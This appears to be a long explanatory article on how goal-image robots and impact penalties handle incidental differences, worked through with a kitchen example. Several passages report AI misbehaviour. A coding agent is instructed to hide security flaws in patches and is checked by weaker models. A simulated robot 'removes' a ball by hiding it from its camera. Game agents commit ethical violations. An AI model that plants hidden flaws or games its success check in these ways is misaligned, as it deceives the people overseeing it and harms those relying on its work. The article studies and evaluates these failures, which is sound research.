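On the easiest growing task, AUP caused 28% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63% and also earned less reward. It caused about 75% on the task of removing red cells. On the hardest task, where yellow cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. An agent penalized simply for distance from the starting grid disturbed fewer green cells than AUP on two of the three tasks without random cells,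 but it consistently earned less reward. On the task with random cells, it usually earned nothing because the grid kept changing whatever the agent did.

These results are sensitive to the set-up. In a second batch of runs on the easiest task, AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Adding auxiliary rewards had helped in the small worlds, but here it lowered the score. The agent scored about 30 points with one or two auxiliary rewards, 9.6 with four and almost none with eight. Turner and colleagues had no explanation for this. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the score from 31 to 12, and at a weight of 5 the agent stopped moving.

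The appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves why AUP is lenient about crates that an agent can push back. If the auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent needs at most $k$ steps to make a change and at most $k$ to undo it, the change can shift what the agent could earn by no more than

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With the discount factor of 0.97 used in SafeLife, an agent can earn a total reward of at most about 33. A change that takes one step to make and one to undo alters the reward the agent can earn by at most 1, or 3% of that maximum. If it takes ten steps each way, the limit is 26%. The same bound applies to the vase and the kitchen cupboard.

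### Learned world models and images

The SafeLife encoder learned from pictures, but the task still came from a reward function. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that nobody had yet run even basic tests in a realistic room, such as whether an agent would walk around the vases. A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaces AUP's auxiliary rewards with any functions that score an action, and tests the result on code editing and text games.

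The closest test to a goal-image planner is from November 2026. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, trains an encoder so that distances have a direction:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(y_i - x_i,\, 0)$$

Training makes the distance from $x$ to $y$ small if $y$ tends to come later in the same recording. A cup that has tipped over never stands up again in the data, so the distance from "tipped" back to "upright" becomes large without anyone labelling it. Hu used this return distance to identify irreversible steps in four small worlds shown as 32-by-32-pixel images. Ranking steps by return distance placed an irreversible step above an ordinary one 95 to 100% of the time. Ranking them by step length in LeWorldModel's latents did so 39 to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

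Planning also improved. With goals forty steps away, planners that used ordinary latent distance failed in 38 to 52% of trials in the cup world, mostly by tipping the cup. Hu's planner adds the distance to the goal and the distance back. It never failed in the cup world, but it failed in a third of trials with a balancing pole. These results are good evidence that a world model can learn reversibility from images alone.

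But the agent could reach every goal scene in these trials by safe steps, so no goal image showed a tipped cup. If one did, an upright cup would be far from the goal by this measure, and the planner would have a strong incentive to tip it. In the kitchen, the crack in the old pane would carry a larger penalty than under ordinary latent distance.

One could add the return distance to the starting scene as a separate penalty with weight $\lambda$, which Hu does not do. Suppose each object contributes separately to the distances, with $f$ the distance from its present state to the pictured one and $b$ the distance back. The object adds $f + b$ to the total if it is left alone and $\lambda b$ if it is changed, so changing it is worse once $\lambda$ exceeds $1 + f/b$. For a change that is as easy to undo as to make, this threshold is 2. For the pane, $b$ is very large and the threshold is barely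 above 1. With a weight of 1.5, the system would return the kettle and spare the pane, using only recordings and one photograph. However, it would also put the vase in the cupboard and leave the loaf unsliced.

### Which options, and whose

The main advantage of these methods is that nobody has to list what the robot must not damage. They can also protect things that the photograph doesn't show. For example, breaking a glass inside a closed cupboard doesn't change how the scene looks, but the robot is still penalized for losing options if its world model predicts that it will find shards the next time it opens the door.

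The designer still has to decide what counts as an option. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is infeasible for a latent of 360,000 numbers, so any real system would use a sample of them. The description of a state can also be too fine, since, as host Daniel Filan points out in the AXRP interview, no agent could put every air molecule back where it was. Krakovna wants the description to be as coarse as possible while still capturing what people care about, and hopes that agents will learn suitable features from doing household tasks.

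The formulas also measure the agent's own options. If the robot puts the vase on top of a tall cupboard, it can fetch it again in a few steps, so the penalty is very small. But the sender may need a ladder, or may not know where to look. And if guests arrive that evening and there are no flowers on the counter, the robot's ability to put them back hasn't helped the sender.

Krakovna thinks that a useful penalty probably can't ignore human preferences. She and her colleagues suggest giving more weight to the options that people value most. If states where the vase is on the counter had enough weight, the robot would incur a large penalty for moving it and would leave it alone. It would leave the vase there even if the sender took the photograph to show that the vase should be moved.

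## The two kinds of error: refusing needed changes and making harmful ones

A robot with a goal image can make two kinds of mistake. In a false authorisation, it treats an incidental difference as a request, as when it clears away the vase. In a false prohibition, it treats a requested change as something to avoid, and so leaves the kettle off its shelf. None of the penalties so far rules out both mistakes, and reducing one usually increases the other. Which mistake to guard against more depends on how much harm each would do.

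### When to act on a difference

Let $p$ be the probability that the sender requested a given pictured difference. Let $r$ be the cost of leaving a requested change undone, and $h$ the cost of making an unwanted one. On average, making the change costs $(1-p)h$ and leaving it costs $pr$, so the robot should make the change only if

$$p > \frac{h}{h+r}$$

Put as odds, $p/(1-p)$ has to exceed $h/r$.

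Two differences in the kitchen show how the threshold depends on $h$ when $r = 1$. The stack of post has moved since last week, and if the robot moves it back when nobody asked, someone will have to look for it. With $h = 2$, the threshold is 0.67. A box of papers has also appeared by the door, and the robot could match the photograph by putting the box out with the recycling. If the papers might matter, $h$ could be 50, which gives a threshold of 0.98. If the sender is equally likely to have wanted either change, with $p = 0.9$ for both, the robot should move the post back but leave the box.

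In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the threshold for any two-way decision and illustrates it with card payments. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. On those figures, the bank should approve a $10 payment that is 60% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely to be, so refusing can be right even when a payment is probably legitimate.

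Errors in estimating $p$ matter most when the threshold is high. If the software estimates 0.99 for both the post and the box when the true figure is 0.95, the robot moves the post either way, but the error leads it to act on the box, at an expected cost of 2.5 instead of 0.95. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple and common, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases correctly. For these classifiers, he suggests finding the working threshold by trial. That is practical for card payments, but in a household, telling a 98% estimate from a 95% one by trial would mean losing many papers.

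### How errors add up

A photograph with many differences gives the robot many chances to go wrong. Suppose there are 20 incidental differences, the robot wrongly acts on each with a probability of 5%, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one unwanted change is then

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Errors on requested changes add up in the same way. If the sender wants five changes and the robot has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing each one, it fails to complete the task $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, of the time. It gets all 25 differences right 28% of the time.

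To bring the chance of any unwanted change down to 5%, the robot would need a false-authorisation rate of about 0.26% per difference. It could reach that rate by requiring more evidence before it acts, but it would then refuse more of the requested changes. For a rough estimate, suppose the robot scores each difference, and the scores of requested and incidental differences form two bell curves of equal width. If one cut-off gives a 5% error rate for each kind, moving it to lower the false-authorisation rate to 0.26% raises the false-prohibition rate to about 31%. A task with five requested changes would then fail 85% of the time. Lowering both rates at once requires a better way of telling requested differences from incidental ones.

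Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the software treats anything new as something the sender wants removed, it may remove the vase, the box and the guests' coats together. This correlation makes flawless runs more likely but bad runs worse. In the extreme case, the robot makes no unwanted changes in 95% of runs and all 20 in the remaining 5%. The average is still one unwanted change per run, as it is with independent errors, so if the harms simply add up, the expected harm is the same.

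The total loss from several errors is not always the sum of the losses from each, though. If the sender wants the kettle, the teapot and the cups out for tea, fetching the cups does little good once the robot has refused to touch the kettle. The value of $r$ for one change can therefore depend on whether the robot will make the others.

### Asking a person

At $p = 0.9$ and $h = 50$, putting the box out costs 5 in expectation and leaving it costs 0.9. If the robot could ask and get a correct answer, it would avoid both costs. Without the question it would leave the box, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption costs less than 0.9. In general, a question is worth

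$$\min\big(pr,\ (1-p)h\big)$$

For the post, at the same $p$, this is only 0.2, because the robot would move the post anyway and probably be right. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.3, the robot should behave as follows.

| | Leave it alone | Ask | Make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post ($h = 2$) | $p$ below 0.30 | $p$ from 0.30 to 0.85 | $p$ above 0.85 |
| The box of papers ($h = 50$) | $p$ below 0.30 | $p$ from 0.30 to 0.994 | $p$ above 0.994 |

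For a change that could do serious harm, the robot should nearly always either ask or do nothing.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a program that chooses among the same three options. LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar software, reads each message the user opens and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something. It then waits, asks, or opens the calendar and fills in an appointment, depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option. The probability also affects how long a question stays on the screen.

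Horvitz also recommends doing less when the user's goal is unclear. If LookOut can't determine the day of a meeting, it opens the calendar at the right week and lets the user choose. The robot could put the box beside the recycling bin instead of in it. Suppose the loss from this is 0.5 if the sender wanted the papers gone, because half the job is left undone, and 2 if they didn't. At $p = 0.9$, the expected loss is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.65$, which is lower than the expected loss from leaving the box where it is.

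The sender may also be half listening. If they answer wrongly 2% of the time, the robot will sometimes throw away papers it should have kept, and the question is worth 0.78 instead of 0.9. The burden of answering is a bigger problem when there are many differences. At 0.3 per question, twenty separate questions would add up to a burden of 6, and most people would rather put the kettle back themselves. A single question such as "Is it only the kettle?" might settle all of them.

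Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high impact penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. This would suit a penalty on lost options, which doesn't show whether the sender wants a loaf sliced or a window pane cracked, but a person can answer that at once. The robot would still put the vase in a cupboard without asking, because the penalty for that is small.

### One weight for many thresholds

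With an impact penalty, a planner makes a change if the improvement in the goal cost exceeds λ times the added impact. This would match the decision rule above if the improvement were $pr$, the impact were $(1-p)h$ and λ were 1. But with a goal image, the improvement depends on how the encoder represents the change, and the impact depends on distance or on lost options. Neither depends on $p$, so adjusting λ can't make up for its absence.

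In a standard test case for impact penalties, adapted from the omelette example, a robot has some wheat and the task of making white bread. Grinding the wheat is irreversible, but a robot that refuses to do it is useless for the task. The robot should grind the wheat, or perhaps check with someone first.

Suppose the robot's goal image is a photograph of a loaf on a board where there is now a bag of wheat. The photograph also shows a cracked window pane that someone has since replaced. The loaf covers 2 patches of the image and the crack covers 3. The penalty is relative reachability without discounting, which is the share of possible states that the robot can no longer reach. There are four possible states, since the wheat may or may not have become bread and the pane may or may not be cracked.

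| Final scene | Distance to the goal image | Penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat, intact pane | 5 | 0 |
| Bread, intact pane | 3 | 0.5 |
| Wheat, cracked pane | 2 | 0.5 |
| Bread, cracked pane | 0 | 0.75 |

The sender wants bread and an intact pane, but that scene can never score best because the scene with wheat and a cracked pane has the same penalty and is closer to the photograph. If λ is below about 6.7, the robot makes the bread and cracks the pane, and if λ is higher, it does neither. Whether any λ works can depend on the camera's position. If the camera had been closer to the board, so that the loaf covered 8 patches, any λ between 12 and 16 would have given the right result.

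The decision rule favors making the bread, since the sender very probably wants it and wasted wheat costs little, but not cracking the pane, since almost nobody wants that and a new pane is expensive. A developer could get the same result by giving each difference its own penalty weight, but would need $p$, $r$ and $h$ to set the weights.

Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely represents how far the designer thinks the reward may be wrong. A goal photograph can show the bread as the user wants it but not the window, and a single value of λ can't represent how far the photograph may be wrong about each.

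### Searching for a workable weight

Developers usually choose λ by trying several values. They could start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, doubt that this seemingly cautious approach is safe. A designer might lower λ a million times with no effect, then skip the safe range and reach a dangerous value on the next step. Armstrong and Levinstein also think there may be no safe range. Even the news that a powerful AI had done something might affect economic policy or the future of AI, so the AI might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

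λ has no safe range in the simple case where a planner uses the same distance for the goal cost and the penalty. Every change then has a threshold of 1, as the earlier calculation showed, so lowering λ from 1.01 to 0.99 takes the robot from doing nothing to reproducing the whole photograph.

Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose exempting the wanted effect from the penalty, since people can describe the good they want from an AI more easily than all the harm it might do. But someone who sends a photograph of the whole kitchen hasn't described the wanted effect separately from the rest.

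Published searches have been fairly coarse. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300, each about three times the one before, and chose the best for each penalty in each grid world. In the bread example with the larger loaf, this search would miss the workable range, because at a weight of 10 the robot makes the bread and cracks the pane, and at 30 it does neither. Lindner and colleagues point out that any fixed step size can fail in this way. Smaller steps would help with the larger loaf, but no weight works for the smaller one.

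Turner and colleagues are more optimistic. They think a designer can probably lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. In their version of the box world, small weights brought side effects back, but their default of 0.67 worked. For the version of the agent that learned without a model of its surroundings, no single weight worked in both the box world and the off-switch world. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but as described earlier, weights that high kept it from ever finishing in the box world.

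With goal images, the robot's first action is also a poor guide to when to stop lowering the penalty weight. Under the earlier penalty of one unit for each object moved, the vase has a higher threshold than the kettle, so the robot removes the vase first as the weight falls. A developer who stops there because the robot has started working will have chosen a weight that leaves the kettle where it is.

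### Adjusting the weight during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed weight with one that changes as the agent works. The designer chooses a target rate of violations, α. After each action the agent receives a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong, and the weight changes by the rule

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

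where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. For example, let α be 5% and $\eta$ be 0.3. A violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and each action without one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 clean actions to cancel one violation, which is how the rule holds the rate at about one in twenty.

The guarantee is that after $n$ actions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

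where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and the weight starts at 0, the limit in this example is 16% after 100 actions and about 6% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. But it requires that the fallback never causes a loss, that every other action has a penalty above zero, and that the agent learns of each loss. Delayed reports only slow the rule down, provided there is a limit to the delay.

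The main experiment used 300 real software problems. For each problem, a coding agent wrote three patches, and about half the time it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models then scored the patches. The simplest patch was the safe fallback, and the penalty measured how far the models' scores for a patch differed from their scores for the fallback. Choosing a patch with a hidden flaw counted as a violation.

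| Setting | Chosen patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the simplest patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates came close to their targets, but the agent lost much of its usefulness. Nearly half of the thorough patches had no hidden flaw, so a system that could recognise them should have kept a good part of the gain from 12% to 29%. The rule limits false authorisations but not false prohibitions.

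In a text adventure game with targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the agent committed avoidable ethical violations at rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty. The rule also adapts when conditions change. In one test, the share of problems with a planted flaw rose from 20% to 80% and later fell back. With a target of 5%, the violation rate stayed between 3.8% and 6.7% in all three phases. In a grid world where the risk of harm rose and fell with the seasons, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with a fixed weight, at nearly the same violation rate.

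Using the rule with goal images would require someone to tell the robot after each change whether it was unwanted. The sender might do this by complaining or by putting the vase back. But if the sender overlooks half of the unwanted changes, an apparent rate of 5% will really be 10%. The robot would also need many decisions to learn from. With the numbers above, the limit after 20 decisions is 60%, which is too high to be much of a safeguard.

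The losses would have to reflect how bad each mistake is, since otherwise losing a box of papers counts the same as moving a stack of post. Even then, the method controls the average loss, and the paper describes it as poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Doing nothing must also count as zero loss, so the guarantee no longer holds if leaving the kettle unreturned counts as a failure.

The rule also depends on a penalty that can separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. Suppose the robot faces the same kitchen every day, the goal cost and the penalty use the same distance, and the target is 5%. The weight would stay near 1, which is the threshold for every change. The robot would remove the vase on about one day in twenty, which meets the target, but it would also return the kettle on only about one day in twenty.

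In the earlier example with a higher penalty for moving the vase, the thresholds are 1.2 for the kettle and 0.5 for the vase. The weight would stay between about 0.5 and 0.8 after the first few days, so the robot would return the kettle every day. It would still remove the vase one day in twenty, because the rule keeps lowering the weight until something goes wrong. With the fixed weight of 1 from that example, the robot would never remove the vase.

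## Showing less than the whole scene: sketches, masks, crops and several images

A single photograph of the whole kitchen doesn't show which changes the sender wants, and no penalty weight can recover that information. The sender can supply it with a drawing of the kettle on its shelf that leaves out the vase, or with photographs from several days that show which details change while the kettle stays in place.

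### Sketches

Sundaresan and colleagues built RT-Sketch in 2024 to use drawings as goals, a compromise between photographs and sentences. The policy takes a line drawing of the finished scene together with recent camera images, and outputs the robot's next movement. Their training data was about 80,000 recordings of a robot doing office and kitchen tasks. They drew the final frames of 500 recordings by hand, showing the table, the drawers and the relevant objects but not the robot's arm. They then trained a network on these and other drawings to convert the remaining final frames into sketches.

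For comparison, they trained a policy of the same design on goal photographs. One test resembles the case of the kettle and the vase. In 15 trials, the robot had to move one object next to another. The researchers added to the starting scene five to nine objects that were absent from the goal image, so each added object was an incidental difference.

| | Goal photograph | Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Position error, no added objects | 3.89 pixels | 3.49 pixels |
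| Position error, added objects | 7.95 pixels | 4.78 pixels |
| Excessive retrying, no added objects | 33% | 6% |
| Excessive retrying, added objects | 67% | 13% |

The position error is the distance, in the camera image, between where the moved object ended up and where it should have been. Excessive retrying means the robot kept grasping and replacing objects to improve the match. In doing so, it sometimes knocked objects off the table or undid its earlier progress.

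Sundaresan and colleagues offer two explanations. The added objects made the scene unlike those in training, and the photograph policy often picked up and put down the wrong object. In one trial it took a blue drinks can instead of a blue bag of crisps. They also think the policy puts too much weight on pixel-level detail and on matching the goal exactly, which would explain why it retried excessively in a third of trials even without added objects.

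The test doesn't show whether the policy was trying to clear the added objects away, because the position error covers only the object the robot was supposed to move. None of the goal photographs showed the added objects, so a further test could include them to separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the clutter itself. If the policy then did well, the mismatch was to blame. The samples are also small, as 67% and 13% are ten and two trials out of 15.

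Sketches may also help during training. Relabelled recordings contain hardly any examples of a robot correctly leaving in place an object that is missing from the goal image. A drawing that omits some of the clutter creates such an example.

The sketch policy sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place, and in one trial with added objects it knocked over a red can while trying to put a green one beside it. It was also less precise with rough drawings. The error was 3.49 pixels with drawings traced over the camera view and 7.21 with freehand ones.

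A sender also can't use this kind of sketch to request a removal. If a sketch may omit whatever doesn't matter, leaving out a vase no longer means that the vase should go. When the sender does want it removed, it will stay on the counter, which is a false prohibition.

### Masks

A mask identifies an object in the current view, so the sender needs no picture of the finished scene. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, software marks the target's pixels at every step, and the policy receives this mask along with the camera image. In simulation, two kinds of robot arm came within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of trials, with both training objects and new ones. Policies that received a close-up photograph of the target learned poorly.

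The mask marks the kettle but not the shelf. In the researchers' pick-up task, the reward function set the goal of lifting the object 30 cm. To have the kettle put back, the sender would have to specify the destination separately, perhaps with a second mask.

The method can also use the mask as a reward. The camera is on the arm, so the target looks larger as the arm approaches, and the reward rises with the fraction $f$ of the image that the mask fills:

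$$R_{\text{mask}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10f}} - 1$$

A target that fills a tenth of the image gives a reward of 0.46 out of a possible 1. The formula has no penalty for disturbing other objects. If the vase stands partly in front of the kettle, the robot can push the vase aside to uncover more of the kettle and raise the reward.

### Crops

The sender can also cut out the part of a photograph that matters. Arnold, Kuroishi and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising Affordances in Predicted Futures*, describe a planner that accepts a goal image smaller than the scene. It considers sequences of grasps, placements and turns, and predicts an image of the result. It then slides the crop $g$ over the predicted image $\hat s$ and keeps the best match:

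$$L(g, \hat s) = \min_{x,\,y}\ \text{MSE}\big(g,\ \hat s_{x,y}\big)$$

Here $\hat s_{x,y}$ is the crop-sized patch of the predicted image at position $(x, y)$, and MSE is the average squared difference between pixels. A crop of a cup on a block specifies that arrangement but not the positions of the other objects.

Because a match anywhere counts, the crop has to include enough of the surroundings to show where the object should go. A crop of the kettle alone may already match the kettle on the table, so the best plan would be to do nothing. If the crop includes the shelf, it may also include a jar that stood beside the kettle last week, and the jar becomes part of the request.

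A crop can specify an object to remove, which Arnold and colleagues call a negative goal. The planner then chooses the plan with the worst match to the crop. In one simulated test, it removed a cup by placing it on a block and lifting the block, which sent the cup flying. It removed one ball by building an unstable slope for the ball to roll down. Another ball was out of reach, so the robot put a block over it to hide it from the camera. With a crop of the vase as a negative goal, a kitchen robot might sweep the vase onto the floor or cover it with a saucepan.

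### Objects as separate goals

Some recent world models split an image into slots, each a short list of numbers that ideally represents one object. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) uses four slots of 128 numbers each. Its planner also divides the goal image into slots, pairs each predicted slot with a goal slot to minimize the total distance, and adds up the squared distances between the pairs. In a simulated stacking task, it succeeded in 42% of episodes, against 20% for a version without slots. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) also compares matched slots.

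Each object gets one slot however much of the image it covers, so a difference in a small kettle need not count for less than a difference in a large vase. When Spieler and colleagues compared the image areas the slots cover instead of the slots themselves, the background and large objects dominated the comparison again, and success at stacking fell to 30%.

The planner still adds up the distances for all the slots, though, so the vase remains part of the request. In the current scene one slot represents the vase, and since the goal image contains no vase, that slot has no good partner. Removing the vase improves the match. The sender could prevent this by tapping the kettle in the photograph, so that the planner counts only the chosen slots $R$:

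$$J = \sum_{k \in R} \lVert \hat s_{\pi(k)} - s_{g,k} \rVert_2^2$$

where $s_{g,k}$ is slot $k$ of the goal image and $\hat s_{\pi(k)}$ is the predicted slot paired with it. Spieler and colleagues don't make such a selection, but it would be a small change to their formula.

The pairing could still match the wrong objects. If a teapot now stands on the shelf, its slot may be closer to the slot of last week's kettle than the slot of the kettle on the table is, and the planner would measure little difference to correct by moving anything. The slots also have to separate objects cleanly. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) compares slot models on a task where an agent pushes a block. SlotContrast isolated the agent and the block from the background, while VideoSAUR mixed features of different objects. If the kettle's slot also contains part of the vase, tapping the kettle selects that part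 too.

### Permitted ranges

A goal can also consist of a few properties with a permitted range for each. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* gives the example of a user who pours milk into a bowl. The system then asks ten questions to find out which of the resulting changes matter and how much variation is allowed. The user selects the bowl and not the milk carton, then the amount in the bowl and not the bowl's location, which may have changed only because the user bumped it. The user then permits anything from 0.28 to 0.32 litres, in any container that holds liquid.

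The answers supply the labels that a photograph lacks. For the kettle, the range might be "anywhere on the shelf, facing any direction", which removes both the vase and unnecessary detail. It also matters whether the user wants that bowl or would accept any container. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) notes that the application must specify whether the robot needs one particular object or may use another in the same role. For example, someone who wants tea may be happy with a different kettle.

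Everything outside the list is free to change, sometimes with unwelcome results. In one of the paper's tests, a container had to hold between 0.42 and 0.45 litres or between 0.48 and 0.52. The simulated robot filled a bowl by emptying a milk carton and one cup into it, then topping it up from a second cup. This solution was correct because the goal didn't mention the cups. When a goal has several ranges, the system plans for each separately, so it can spoil one container's level while filling another. The researchers leave support for ranges that the robot must avoid to future work.

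### Several photographs of success

A sender who would rather not draw or answer questions can send several photographs in which the kettle is where it should be. In *DisCo RL*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) fit a bell curve to between 30 and 50 examples of success and reward the agent for reaching a state $s$ that is likely under that curve:

$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(s - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

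Here $\mu$ is the average of the examples and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, each one's weight is 1 divided by its variance, so features that differ a lot between examples get little weight.

Suppose the sender has four photographs of the kitchen, with these positions in centimetres.

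| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, along the shelf | 19 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Post, along the counter | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 500 | 0.002 |

Being 10 cm away from the average position adds a penalty of 100 for the kettle and 0.1 for the post. Nasiriany and colleagues also set very small weights to zero. With their cut-off of 0.25, the post in this example would not count.

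The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that had to put a red object into a box and ignore three others. The arm ended up about as close to the goal as an agent trained on the true reward. The covariance can also express a relation, such as "the kettle is beside the tray, wherever the tray is". A single bell curve fails if an object has two acceptable places. If the kettle is on the shelf in half the photographs and on the stove in the other half, its average position is in mid-air. The researchers combine several bell curves for such cases.

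The method fails when an incidental feature is the same in every example. If all four photographs were taken before the vase arrived, its absence has zero variance. The formula would then divide by zero, so the developer has to set a minimum variance, and "no vase" receives the highest weight that this minimum allows. Removing the vase now counts more toward the robot's goal than it did with one photograph.

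More photographs help only if the feature varies between them. If the post is on the left of the counter on half of all days, five photographs from random days will match on this only 6% of the time. But if a vase is on the counter on just 5% of days, all five photographs will lack one 77% of the time.

A photograph that would settle the question may not exist. If the kettle left its shelf before the vase arrived, the two have never been in place together, so no one could have photographed the scene the sender wants. Someone would have to stage it or make the image with editing software.

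The same weakness probably affects learning from demonstrations. *SparTa* (2026) matches objects across several demonstrations of a task and looks for the tightest description of the conditions before and after each change. If a vase stood in the same spot beside the kettle in every demonstration, that description could well include the vase.

### Scenes that are not goals

The four pictured differences in the kitchen show what a robot can learn from the non-goal scenes that Batra and colleagues suggested. Suppose each condition in the request is one of these differences, and the task is done when a scene meets every condition. One goal photograph leaves 16 possible lists of conditions. The table adds one piece of evidence at a time.

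| New evidence | Possible lists left |
|---|---|
| The current kitchen is not a goal | 15 |
| A scene with the kettle on its shelf, no vase, and today's post and light is a goal | 3 |
| A scene with no kettle on the shelf and no vase is not a goal | 2 |
| A scene with the kettle on its shelf and the vase on the counter is a goal | 1 |

The robot already has one non-goal, the current kitchen, since the sender wouldn't ask for help if the task were already done. But this rules out only the empty list. The third row is more useful because it shows that an empty counter is not enough and the kettle has to be on its shelf. This guards against a false prohibition. No non-goal can show that the vase can stay, so only a goal scene with a vase in it rules out the false authorisation.

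Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) consider it time-consuming and counter-intuitive to ask users for images of failure, so in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* they collect these in advance. They photographed objects in many arrangements to create 122 tasks, each with about 25 images of success and 45 of failure. They trained a network on these images to turn a few images of success into a classifier that recognises the goal. For a new task, the user supplies only five images of success. In a simulated navigation task, agents trained with this method found the right object in 78% of trials, compared with 33% for pixel distance and 44% for distance in a learned latent space.

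Training on many tasks can also solve the problem of features that never vary in the user's examples. Xie and colleagues placed the robot's arm at random in the training images, so the network could learn that its position doesn't matter. It should then ignore the arm even if all five of a user's photographs show it in the same pose. But on a real robot, the most common failure involved distractor objects not in the training data. A newly arrived vase would be such an object. The researchers suggest training with a wider range of distractors.

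Nasiriany and colleagues use examples from earlier tasks in another way. They collect pairs of scenes for each object. One scene shows the final arrangement, and the other shows an intermediate one in which, say, the red block is already in its final place while the other blocks may be anywhere. With 30 to 50 such pairs, the method learns that only the red block's position has to match. Given a new final arrangement, it produces a goal that requires the red block to be where the arrangement shows it and lets the other blocks be anywhere.

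They used this to break a long task into steps, but it would also suit the kitchen. After learning from pairs in which only the kettle is back in place, a robot could turn any photograph of the kitchen into a request about the kettle, and the sender would only have to choose the kettle. However, their version mostly works with known object positions, so a kitchen robot would first have to estimate those positions from its camera images.

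### Leaving the vase out does not protect it

All these methods can remove the robot's reason to take the vase away, but none gives it a reason to be careful with the vase. The simulated robot that filled the bowl, for example, was free to empty the carton and a cup because the goal included neither. This is the difference between ignoring and preserving described earlier.

Showing less can even put other objects at greater risk. The whole photograph gave the fruit bowl some protection because the bowl stands in the same place in both pictures, but a crop of the kettle and its shelf leaves the bowl out and so doesn't protect it.

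An impact penalty can restore this protection. Suppose the kettle is now out of view in a cupboard, the goal covers only its six patches on the shelf, and the penalty measures distance from the starting scene across the whole image. Returning the kettle lowers the goal cost by 6 and adds a penalty of $6\lambda$. Removing the vase leaves the goal cost unchanged and adds a penalty of $10\lambda$. With any λ between 0 and 1, the robot returns the kettle and leaves the vase alone, which no λ achieved when both terms covered the whole scene.

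The weight $\lambda$ still matters if the vase stands in front of the cupboard and the robot has to move it to reach the kettle. The penalty for the whole job is then $16\lambda$ unless the robot puts the vase back afterwards. If it can't put the vase back and $\lambda$ is above 0.375, the robot will leave the kettle where it is.

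## Inferring which differences were meant

When the sender provides only a photograph of the whole scene and isn't available to answer questions, the robot can still estimate how likely it is that each difference was requested. It can base this on how quickly rooms change, what people have done in this room, and what people usually want.

### A model of drift

Suppose the kitchen contains 12 objects. The sender wants one of them moved, and each of the other 11 has a 10% chance of having moved since the photograph. The expected number of incidental differences is 11 × 0.1 = 1.1. In 31% of cases there are none, and the robot can match the photograph. If three objects differ, say the kettle, the vase and the post, and the robot has no other information, each has a one-in-three chance of being the one the sender wants moved. That is below the 0.67 probability the robot needed before moving the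 post in the earlier example.

The robot should expect more differences when the photograph is older. The table assumes that an object's chance of moving stays at 10% a week. The last column shows how often the robot would be right if it picked one of the differing objects at random.

| Age of the photograph | Chance that an object has moved | Expected incidental differences | A random pick is the request |
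|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.5% | 0.16 | 92% |
| One week | 10% | 1.1 | 60% |
| Four weeks | 34% | 3.8 | 24% |

If the sender wants exactly one change and the robot has counted three differences, the age doesn't help the robot identify the requested change. Each object still has a one-in-three chance of being the one the sender wanted changed.

Roboticists already model how long objects stay in place. *Perpetua* (2025) describes the persistence filter, which starts from the probability that an object is still there after a given time and updates it as the camera detects or misses the object. *PreSIST* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to inform that starting probability.

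The filter also allows for detection errors, which can look like drift. Suppose an object has a 90% chance of still being in place, and the camera misses 5% of objects that are there and falsely detects 2% of objects that aren't. If the camera doesn't detect the object, there is still a 31% chance that it never moved.

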